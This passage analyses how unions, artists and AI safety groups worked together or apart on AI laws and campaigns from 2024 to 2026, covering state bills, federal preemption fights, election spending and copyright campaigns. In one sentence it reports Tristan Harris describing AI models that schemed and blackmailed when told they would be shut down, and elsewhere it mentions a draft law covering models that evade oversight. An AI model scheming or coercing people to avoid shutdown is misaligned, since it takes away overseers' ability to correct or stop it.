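New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Encode had worked on, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December in return for changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The New York law is still stricter than SB 53 on some points. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, a new office inside the state's financial regulator will supervise them, and repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million.

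It is unclear whether any union lobbied for either law, and neither is known to have drawn a campaign by actors like the one in September 2024. This isn't very surprising, because the part of both laws that affects workers most directly covers reporting safety problems, which matters mainly to employees of AI labs, who mostly have no union. SB 53 was also a less dramatic cause, because Newsom had asked experts for advice after his veto and the new bill followed much of it. In California, labor also had its own bill awaiting his decision.

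### The "No Robo Bosses" bill

That bill was SB 7, which the state labor federation sponsored and Senator Jerry McNerney carried. It covered automated decision systems, or software that scores, ranks or judges workers. Employers would have had to tell workers in writing that they used such a system for decisions about their jobs. They could not have relied on software alone to discipline or fire someone, and a human would have had to review the case.

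The bill passed both chambers with strong support, according to *Federation*, a publication of the AFL-CIO's Maritime Trades Department. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He objected that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

Newsom's veto of SB 7 is hard to reconcile with his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He had objected that SB 1047 ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. SB 7 addressed such decisions, including whether a worker loses a job. He may have thought the drafting too broad, but the two vetoes together suggest that the setting was never his main objection.

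A more convincing explanation is the difference in who had to comply. SB 53 imposes paperwork on a handful of rich companies, several of which already published a similar framework, while SB 7 would have applied to employers across the state. If that is right, it also helps explain why safety groups are not known to have taken a position on SB 7. A safety group that endorses a workplace bill opposes the whole business lobby, including companies that might otherwise have no opinion about rules for frontier developers, whereas a union that endorses a frontier-model bill annoys only a few labs it doesn't bargain with.

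At a 2026 press conference in the state capitol, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and the heads of five state federations continued the unions' push for state AI laws. The California federation has since promoted what it calls its most ambitious AI agenda so far. The maritime unions' report of the press conference again uses "existential risks" and "AI safety" to mean threats to jobs, privacy and civil rights.

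### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its purpose, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". That wording combines union-style criticism of oligarchs with the fear of losing control of AI voiced by safety groups such as PauseAI.

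The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department toward international agreements on a ban. Cappelletti's Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

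A great deal depends on the definition. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their own summary, give two tests, and meeting either is enough:

- The system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- The system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

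The second test is close to what safety advocates fear. The first is much looser than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system only has to match people across a broad range. A strict regulator could apply it to products already on sale, many of which match people at a lot of tasks. Casar does not seem to want this, since he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and talked about medical breakthroughs. But the first test would probably do more than the second for a worker afraid of being replaced, because AI can take someone's job without being better than everyone at everything.

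The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. It leaves the threshold for deception to be decided later, and that decision could matter as much as the main definition.

No union is known to have taken a position on it, although Sanders is one of labor's closest allies in the Senate. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, speaking for themselves. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told AP that an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course.

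Steinhauser credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach." Steinhauser's group, though founded to warn about advanced AI, did not back the ban. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI have asked for a ban in general terms, but that doesn't amount to endorsing this text, with its particular definitions and penalties.

Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Within days, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) said Congress would probably do nothing significant on AI before the November elections.

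### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

The issue that united the two sides first came up in May 2025, when House Republicans added a provision to that year's large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. "AI models" covered the kind of law Encode was promoting in California, and "automated decision systems" covered the kind the unions were promoting there. Deepfake laws were also at risk. Each group therefore had reason to see the provision as a threat to its own bill, even if it didn't care about the others.

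Opponents of the AI preemption measure organized quickly. On May 19, more than 140 organizations wrote to House leaders, according to *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that ran several of the later letters. Two days later, Encode and three groups concerned with children and young people led a separate appeal from 77 organizations, Common Sense Media (2025) announced.

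On June 18, the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other labor organizations also sent senators their own letter asking them to remove the provision. The signers included SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America East and the stagehands' union IATSE, as well as unions of electricians, ironworkers, boilermakers, painters and elevator constructors. Members of these construction unions build data centers and so earn money from AI's growth, but the unions still wanted states to be able to regulate AI.

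Most of that letter lists harms at work, from secret algorithms that set nurses' schedules to the monitoring of warehouse workers in bathrooms. But the unions also made a safety advocate's argument, one that doesn't depend on any particular harm, when they wrote that AI was changing so fast that it was "difficult to predict" what systems would be capable of next year, let alone in ten.

The Senate version tied federal broadband money to a state's acceptance of the moratorium. On June 25, AFT, SEIU, National Nurses United and Actors' Equity joined the safety groups ARI and Encode in signing a second Demand Progress letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The letter is mainly about discrimination, children and deepfakes, but it also warns about AI that helps people attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons. The signatories acknowledged that they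 would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then proposed a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five. On June 30, the AFL-CIO told senators to reject it as "dangerously worse than the original version" and to vote for an amendment from Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey that would remove the moratorium altogether. Blackburn abandoned the compromise. She represents Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act protects musicians and other performers from unauthorized AI copies of their voices. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

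Such a lopsided vote can't be credited to the unions and safety groups alone. Republican state officials also objected to the provision, and once it was clearly losing, senators had no reason to be seen defending it. The unions and safety groups can fairly claim that they opposed it early and refused the five-year deal.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried again through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. The AFL-CIO called it "outrageous" to reopen the question only months after the 99–1 vote. SAG-AFTRA had not signed the June letter that ARI and Encode signed, but it signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), along with AFT, SEIU, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), Encode and the Alliance for Secure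 AI. This letter included the earlier warning about biological weapons.

Within about 14 months, the actors' union twice signed a text that mentions biological weapons. The first, in 2024, supported a bill whose whole purpose was to prevent disasters. The second means less, because in 2025 the union was defending states' power to pass AI laws, several of which it had lobbied for, and the text mentioned the weapons in only part of one sentence.

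Signing one of these letters is also weak evidence of contact between the signatories. The November list has well over 200 names, including school superintendents, nuclear watchdogs and a group opposed to a data center in Landover. PauseAI, ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute are not on it. Of the five safety organizations with the largest part in this history, only Encode signed the Demand Progress letters, and it was the one already looking for allies of every kind.

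State politicians again provided much of the opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports that 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent from 43 states asked Congress not to override their states' AI laws. The final defense bill, published on December 7, did not include preemption.

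Four days later, President Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. But the order gave states a reason to expect lawsuits, and the administration then proposed national legislation that would limit what states could do.

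### The 2026 letter on workers

In spring 2026, forty organizations sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the center of any federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, We Build Progress and Workshop. The unions that signed included the AFL-CIO, AFT, AFSCME, SEIU, CWA, the food and commercial workers and the Writers Guild of America West. The safety groups ARI and Encode also signed. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress, according to a May 7 note on the letter's page.

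The letter is about employers' use of AI and covers workers' rights, discrimination, privacy and the economic stability of working families. It praises bills on workplace surveillance and better labor-market data, condemns the December executive order, and asks House Democrats' new commission on AI to follow the advice of members who know about labor protections. It does not mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control.

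This reverses the pattern of SB 1047, where a union endorsed a bill that safety advocates had written about their own concerns. It is also the best evidence so far that labor has influenced the safety groups, since better employment data does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The evidence is still modest, because signing the letter required little of the safety groups. The letter has no bill number and no specific rule for employers, so it didn't commit Encode to anything like SB 7. Its central demand was that federal law set minimum standards that states can exceed, which ARI and Encode were already fighting for. The Future of Life Institute's signature is the weakest evidence, because lawmakers had already received the letter without it. A safety group using its own lobbying time on a workplace bill would be stronger evidence.

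### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft that came closest to dividing the two sides, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy them.

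In exchange, safety advocates would have got much of what they wanted at the national level. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, in nearly the same terms as SB 53, and to address the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", saying that transparency, audits and whistleblower protection would move to the national level and that state attorneys general could enforce them.

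On paper, unions had less to lose from the draft. Most of what labor wants from the states concerns how AI is used, such as requiring a human check before software fires someone, and the draft left that alone. It also funded workforce training. Creative workers would have lost more, since Trahan's office said the draft would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on labeling AI-generated content.

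Safety advocates and unions both rejected the deal, though either could have accepted it without the other. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against a ban on state laws. Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did not justify preempting the states. AFT president Randi Weingarten and flight attendants' union president Sara Nelson answered with a "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* and called the act a giveaway to the AI industry.

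The fullest argument came in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter of June 18. AFT, AFSCME, CWA, SEIU and the Writers Guild of America West signed it alongside the Alliance for Secure AI and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group. They argued that the line between development and deployment does not hold:

1. Suppose a state forbids an AI system to help a user make a biological weapon. That looks like a rule about what a deployed product does.
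2. The reliable way to comply is to train the model to refuse, and training is development.
3. So a company can say that almost any rule about a model's behavior regulates development, and ask a court to strike it down.
4. A state attorney general with a small budget may give up before the case begins, so the ban would work even if the companies' argument was wrong.

The fourth step is the strongest because it depends only on lawyers being expensive. The third is convincing for laws on biological weapons but weaker for some of the other laws that the signatories thought were in danger. They listed California's AB 1836, on replicas of dead performers, but a studio can comply by getting the estate's permission, without retraining a model. The warning was probably still useful for recruiting artists, and the National Association of Voice Actors and several musicians' and songwriters' groups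 signed.

The letter also comes closest to a union position on the frontier laws themselves. Its signatories called the draft's rules on audits and on enforcement by state attorneys general "legitimate proposals", but complained that nothing in the draft would make a company keep a dangerous product off the market. SB 53 doesn't do that either. By signing, five unions asked for more than the safety advocates had won in California, though only in passing and while opposing something else.

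The safety groups had their own reasons to turn down a three-year freeze, so their refusal is not evidence of loyalty to labor. Many of them expect AI to change enormously in that time and would want states free to respond. Because they refused, the unions never had to find out whether the safety groups would abandon the alliance for a good enough offer. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action and noted that industry groups also opposed it. The draft had not become law when the Senate left for the midterms.

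A later bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, is only partly relevant here. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), published on November 13, objects that the bill would override the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies, and would speed up data center construction in return for token protection for electricity customers. That is a form of preemption, but it appears to concern where data centers go and who pays for their power, rather than laws on models or workplace software. AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry's power, has signed several of the same letters as the unions, but it is not a safety group in the sense used here. No union or safety group is known to have taken a position on the bill, though the construction unions might well favor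 it.

### Election money

By 2026 the fight over state AI laws had moved into the congressional elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It supports candidates who favor light rules and says it wants AI regulated at the federal level.

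On June 18, the day of the letter against the Great American AI Act, two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched a rival group called Guardrails Alliance. According to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026), its money came from technology workers, unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million, while the other side had more than $100 million.

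In October it bought its first general-election advertisements, spending $1.2 million against three House candidates whom Leading the Future supported: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). By then Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million, over a hundred times what its opponents were spending on those three races.

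Pressure from technology workers probably had more effect than the advertisements. After employees in the industry objected, Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future, about twenty times the cost of the Guardrails campaign. Most of these employees had no union, but they had leverage over the labs that the actors lacked, because Brockman needs OpenAI's researchers to keep working there.

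On the same day as the advertisements, Guardrails Action sent candidates a letter of demands. It warned that politicians would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

It is doubtful how far this counts as joint work between unions and safety advocates. Unions gave money to Guardrails Alliance, but Constantin does not name them or say how much they gave. Its founders come from progressive politics, not groups that fear human extinction, and the term "guardrails" covers everything from chatbots for children to frontier models.

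The unions also have their own election operations, which they want to use to support their own bills. Shuler and the state federations said in Sacramento that any candidate who wants working people's support must back sensible AI rules. That threat is larger than $1.2 million in advertising but harder to carry out, because unions also judge candidates on wages, health care and the right to organize. Gomez, for example, was the political director of a nurses' union before he entered politics, yet a super PAC that unions helped fund was now paying for advertisements against him.

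## What have safety groups and artists campaigned for together?

Safety groups and artists have run very few campaigns together. Unions, artists' associations and media companies organized the largest artists' campaigns since 2024 themselves, and those have been about training data and deepfakes. Some actors and musicians signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, and a group of filmmakers founded a coalition after two critics of Silicon Valley got them interested in the subject. The clearest joint effort was a march of a few hundred people in London, which PauseAI organized with a new group co-founded by a former film story editor.

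### What artists object to

Developers train generative AI on huge numbers of copied works, mostly from the web, and users can then generate new work in much the same styles in seconds, for almost nothing. Artists complain that companies took their work without permission, credit or payment, and that the resulting products now compete with them for commissions. The second complaint goes beyond ordinary piracy, because a model trained on a novel may reduce sales of the author's later books as well as of the novel itself.

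AI image generators affected illustrators early. Noveck and O'Brien (2023), in *‘I had rent due yesterday, and I’m $200 short’*, profiled Kelly McKernan, a painter who was behind on rent and one of the first artists to sue AI companies. Other artists probably had similar trouble, since online job posts for image creation fell after image generators appeared.

Animation workers have set out the demands most fully. Before the Annecy animation festival in June 2025, 25 unions and associations signed a statement, which Cartoon Brew published. They borrowed three principles from a research brief by the International Labour Organization:

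- Consent. Developers should train on copyrighted work only with the author's informed permission.
- Compensation. Creators and performers should get fair pay when AI-generated content uses their work, voice or likeness.
- Control. Creators should be able to govern how AI systems use, adapt or reproduce their work and identities, and should know enough about AI to bargain over it.

A company can satisfy the demand for compensation with money, but consent and control include the right to refuse. These animators sounded ready to refuse, calling generative AI a technology that "seeks not to support artists, but to destroy them."

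The law has not given artists a clear right to refuse the use of their work in AI training. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and courts are still deciding how far it covers training. European Union law lets developers copy works for "text and data mining" unless the owner opts out. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, objects that this puts the burden on artists and pays them nothing. It also doubts that the exceptions cover generative AI, because EU law does not allow exceptions that conflict with the normal commercial use of a work.

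### Campaigns that artists ran without safety groups

On October 22, 2024, about three weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, thousands of artists published a protest against the unlicensed use of creative works to train AI. They called it "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and said it must not be permitted. Fortune's *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024) lists Thom Yorke, Robert Smith, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actors Julianne Moore and Kevin Bacon among the signatories. This much larger group wanted protection for artists, whereas the Hollywood figures behind the Artists for Safe AI letter had told Newsom in September that protecting artists was not their cause.

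The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' and media organizations, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" on January 22, 2026, with support from nearly 800 creators. The musicians' union AFM is a member, according to Allegro's *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026), and the Authors Guild thanked George Saunders, Jodi Picoult and Jonathan Franzen for signing. Supporters filled their social media accounts with images of static, and the campaign bought full-page newspaper ads.

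The campaign's organizers want licensing, strong enforcement and a right to opt out of training. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) explains that their main evidence is the licenses several AI companies have already signed, which show that a market for permission exists. A reader commenting on the article argued that if companies still buy licenses while others train for free, free training has not destroyed the market. But free training can harm the market without destroying it, because sellers get a worse price when customers can take the goods anyway, even if some still pay.

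The organizers also made a patriotic argument. They warned that unlicensed training was filling the internet with "AI slop", which risked "AI model collapse" (models getting worse as they learn from other models' output) and so endangered America's superiority in AI. They want American AI to stay ahead using properly licensed material, which is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's call for a pause.

California's AB 412 addresses the problem that artists often can't find out whether a company has used their work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had pushed to widen SB 1047's whistleblower protections, announced the bill in March 2025. It would require developers to tell copyright owners, on request, how their works were used in training, and would let owners sue developers that didn't answer. SAG-AFTRA sponsored it with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors.

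The bill stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee that year. *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over* (Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura, 2025) describes a packed hearing at Stanford in December, where OpenAI was the only AI company that agreed to testify. Industry groups said that developers could not realistically identify every copyrighted work in their data and would have to expose trade secrets. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, objected that federal copyright law limits what states can do, and she and half a dozen colleagues thought a court would probably strike the bill down. Bauer-Kahan disagreed and said she would revise it, since companies would sue over any bill she wrote.

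Jason George, who had backed SB 1047, also testified, this time about work. He told the reporters he thought all voice artists would be "in trouble" within three to five years.

In June 2026, SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures, roughly one for every ten members, on a letter asking Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI deepfakes. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) quotes a statement by the union's president, Sean Astin: "Unchecked AI can ruin lives." In 2024, Astin was among the actors who took the danger of AI disasters most seriously. As president, he put the union's name to a letter about deepfakes, the harm its members know best.

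### A coalition that grew out of a film

The Creators Coalition on AI, which launched in December 2025, has closer ties to people who fear advanced AI. Those ties began with a podcast made by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that started out criticizing social media. Jonathan Wang, who produced the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, had listened to hundreds of hours of it, and he and the film's co-director Daniel Kwan arranged to meet the center's Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. In the center's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Kwan recalls that Harris and Raskin got in touch again soon after ChatGPT came out and asked how much the filmmakers knew about what was coming.

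They responded with a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American theaters in March 2026. Kwan sent Harris and Raskin's talk "The AI Dilemma" to Ted Tremper, who became another of the film's producers. The film team interviewed more than 40 people, including three heads of AI companies, and the film covers both human extinction and AI's promise. According to Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, Harris' warnings alerted Kwan to the dangers of AI.

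The Center for Humane Technology works on many harms, and its founders came to AI through social media, so it is not quite a safety group in the sense used here. But Harris shares the safety advocates' central fear. He told Den of Geek about AI models that schemed and blackmailed when told they would be shut down, and he thought governments could agree on limits to "uncontrollable AI".

Harris and Raskin had said for years that AI needed its own version of the nuclear war film *The Day After*. Kwan saw that this was difficult because nuclear war has one obvious worst case to show on screen, while AI could go wrong in so many ways that "you could make a million movies". He hoped viewers would leave sure of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want."

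The coalition came out of the same work. Kwan saw Silicon Valley moving quickly while the film industry seemed paralyzed. He, Wang and their colleagues brought Hollywood's union leaders together and asked what job losses they faced and how they defined AI. Wang concluded that the coming contract talks were heading for a "train wreck" because people had not agreed on basic definitions. He wanted the coalition to be a neutral place to get help.

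The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt announced the group in a HitRecord video, *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*. He invited YouTubers, podcasters and film crews as well as well-known Hollywood figures, and planned to use public pressure, collective action, possibly lawsuits, and eventually legislation. He said the threat came from companies' "unethical business practices", not from generative AI itself, which he found "super exciting".

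The coalition's founders took up AI partly because of Harris and Raskin, but they then asked unions what the problems were and built a program around the answers. Gordon-Levitt did not mention extinction or loss of control in the announcement. Nothing in the interview or the announcement suggests that the center funds or runs the coalition. It seems to have been started by friends who shared a worry about AI and decided to act on it in their own industry.

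Gordon-Levitt has since become blunter. At a dinner in September 2026, he said of today's AI companies that "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’*). He was objecting to how the companies operate, so one that changed its conduct could presumably carry on.

Another Hollywood group has taken a more cooperative approach. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, describes private talks that the producer Kathleen Kennedy organized between actors, Oscar winners, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. In August the group published a framework in favor of "human-controlled AI". The group most likely means that people should make the creative decisions on a film, while ControlAI would use nearly the same words about whether humanity survives.

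Safety advocates have also recruited creators to spread the advocates' message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship for experienced online creators, which ended with an event in Berkeley, and on a wider effort to sponsor social media posts and work with influencers such as the author and YouTuber Hank Green. Unlike a joint campaign, this outreach was meant to explain superintelligence to a mass audience and did not address the creators' own pay and copyrights.

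### Artists who signed the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, exactly one year after the artists' protest against unlicensed training (Nolan, 2025). More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter, and the count has more than doubled since. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am as signatories.

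Fry and Gordon-Levitt gave different reasons. Fry made the safety advocates' argument, saying superintelligence would be a power "that we could neither understand nor control". Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI also needed to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and earn fortunes from advertising, and said this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence.

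The institute doesn't use "superintelligence" that way, and it wants companies to keep building controllable tools. By its definition, chatbots that flatter teenagers, feeds of AI-generated video and programs that imitate actors' voices fall far short of superintelligence, so the ban would still allow nearly everything Gordon-Levitt complained of. The researcher Stuart Russell, another signatory, didn't consider it a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The broad wording helped attract signatories as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but it also makes it hard to tell from a signature what the signer would support in a bill.

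The institute's arguments for the statement gave artists and workers a reason to support it. Hardin's list of dangers began with economic displacement and disempowerment and ended with extinction, and the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre attacked AI "designed to replace people". But the statement itself does not mention copyright, consent or jobs, and the press release names no union officers among the signatories.

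The press release also overstated its polling. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who told pollsters they supported today's unregulated development, so it would count someone who wants AI companies to move fast under sensible rules. A better measure from the same poll is the 64% who thought developers should wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable.

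### The London march

At the end of February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Harry Atkinson, the former story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. It wants citizens' assemblies, made up of ordinary people, to make legally binding decisions on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the peak crowd at about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. The march was small for a London protest but the largest on AI that Britain had seen. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

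Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told the crowd that they came from different organizations with different concerns, including safety, labor and art, but had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". Irina Tavera, also of PauseAI, spoke about autonomous weapons and compared the present to the dawn of nuclear weapons, when countries could choose to cooperate. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked whether the crowd trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children, and people shouted "no" to each.

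Transformer met artists in the crowd. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come together, and one of them had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". She said that many people in her field were very worried because AI was "just scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". Her friend feared a time when they would no longer make work at all, and they worried about what the loss of creativity would do to humanity. A musician named Andy did not want an outright ban and proposed allowing AI only for legitimate uses, under a kind of licensing scheme.

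These are reasons to dislike generative AI, but they only loosely support PauseAI's treaty. The illustrators object to models that already exist, and Andy's scheme would regulate how AI is used instead of how it is trained. Other marchers cared most about data centers and water, which Transformer found to be one of the most prominent issues at the march. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence worried about extinction, although he doubted that current models were anywhere near capable of causing it.

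"Slow down" was general enough for all of them to shout. Lurken argued that nobody had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing unlikely but very serious future ones. That seems right as a basis for a march, because marchers do not have to specify what should happen to a model that an illustrator hates and a safety researcher considers harmless.

### A plan to pay for artists' lawsuits

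The idea of an alliance through the courts is older than any of these campaigns. In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research program AI Safety Camp, asked for money on Manifund, a website where people seek donors for charitable projects. He wanted to help artists and others sue AI companies, and he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People who have spent a decade or more on the problem of controlling advanced AI have made little progress, while companies have scaled up their models quickly. Researchers need time.
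2. Companies keep scaling because broader models have more profitable uses. Damages and court orders would cut into those profits.
3. Courts can't act on a future catastrophe, but they can act on harm that has already happened, such as copying an illustrator's work.
4. So lawsuits over present harms would also block paths to extinction, without waiting for new laws or international agreements.

Ellen also hoped that paying for lawsuits would repair relations with artists and AI ethics researchers, who had "started to get cross with us". He said he had already talked with leaders of the Authors Guild, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. The last two later co-sponsored AB 412.

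He asked for $40,000 to cover six months of his own time. With more money, he would fund one of several projects costing $40,000 to $48,000 each, including research for a European copyright case and support for Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer.

The reception was mixed at best. One commenter asked why suing companies would cause less conflict than working with them, and objected to funding someone who regularly criticized the safety community in public, but would rather have paid him to lead a protest march. Ellen warned that a badly prepared case could set a precedent that hurt later plaintiffs. The only money offered in the discussion was $500 from another commenter, who admired Ellen's willingness to criticize his own side.

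In a later list of lawsuits against OpenAI, Ellen, who posts as Remmelt, wrote that Trupia's case had stalled and that courts had partly dismissed a few of the others.

Europe has also been harder than he expected. He had thought copyright violations "pretty straight-forward to establish", especially in the EU. But a German appeal court ruled for LAION, which compiled a vast dataset of images for AI training, and held that the mining exceptions cover such training. Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker* adds that an opt-out in ordinary language is not enough, because software must be able to read it and act on it, and that the owner has to prove the opt-out was valid. A painter who writes "no AI training" on her website may therefore not have reserved her rights. The plaintiff has appealed to Germany's Federal Supreme Court.

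In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, the largest copyright recovery on record. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 titles, and the authors had no known help from safety donors. American class-action lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so a strong case against a rich defendant doesn't need donor funding. Ellen's plan would have mattered most for weaker or smaller cases, which are the least likely to slow down an AI lab.

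### Would a win for artists slow frontier AI?

Ellen's argument depends on artists' victories getting in the way of frontier models. The campaigns differ a great deal in how likely that is.

| Campaign | Who ran it | What would satisfy it | Effect on frontier models if it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 protest | Artists | No unlicensed training | Higher costs, or missing data if owners refused |
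| "Stealing Isn't Innovation" | Artists' groups, unions, media industry | Licenses, enforcement, a right to opt out | Mostly higher costs |
| AB 412 | SAG-AFTRA and two artists' groups | Disclosure to copyright owners | Indirect, by giving plaintiffs evidence |
| NO FAKES letter | SAG-AFTRA | A federal law on deepfakes | Almost none |
| Creators Coalition on AI | Filmmakers and actors | Better conduct by AI companies | Unclear |
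| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | A ban until scientists and the public agree | Would stop the most advanced work |
| London march | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | Slower development, citizens' assemblies | Would slow it, if governments acted |

Cost has not been much of an obstacle so far. Anthropic's settlement is less than 0.2% of the nearly $1 trillion in spending commitments the company has disclosed. If it paid the same price for ten times as many books, the bill would be $15 billion, still under 2%. The comparison is crude because those commitments run over many years and cover far more than training, but the gap is very wide. License fees would burden universities and startups more than the companies safety advocates fear most.

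A trial could have cost the company far more. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work willfully infringed. For 500,000 books, the theoretical maximum is $75 billion, fifty times the settlement, and even a fraction of that might have forced a young company to cut back. This is the strongest version of Ellen's argument. But the authors had little reason to go that far, because a ruined company couldn't pay them, and clients decide whether to settle even when someone else pays their lawyers. A donor who hoped to slow AI would be funding plaintiffs with an interest in stopping just short of ruining the company.

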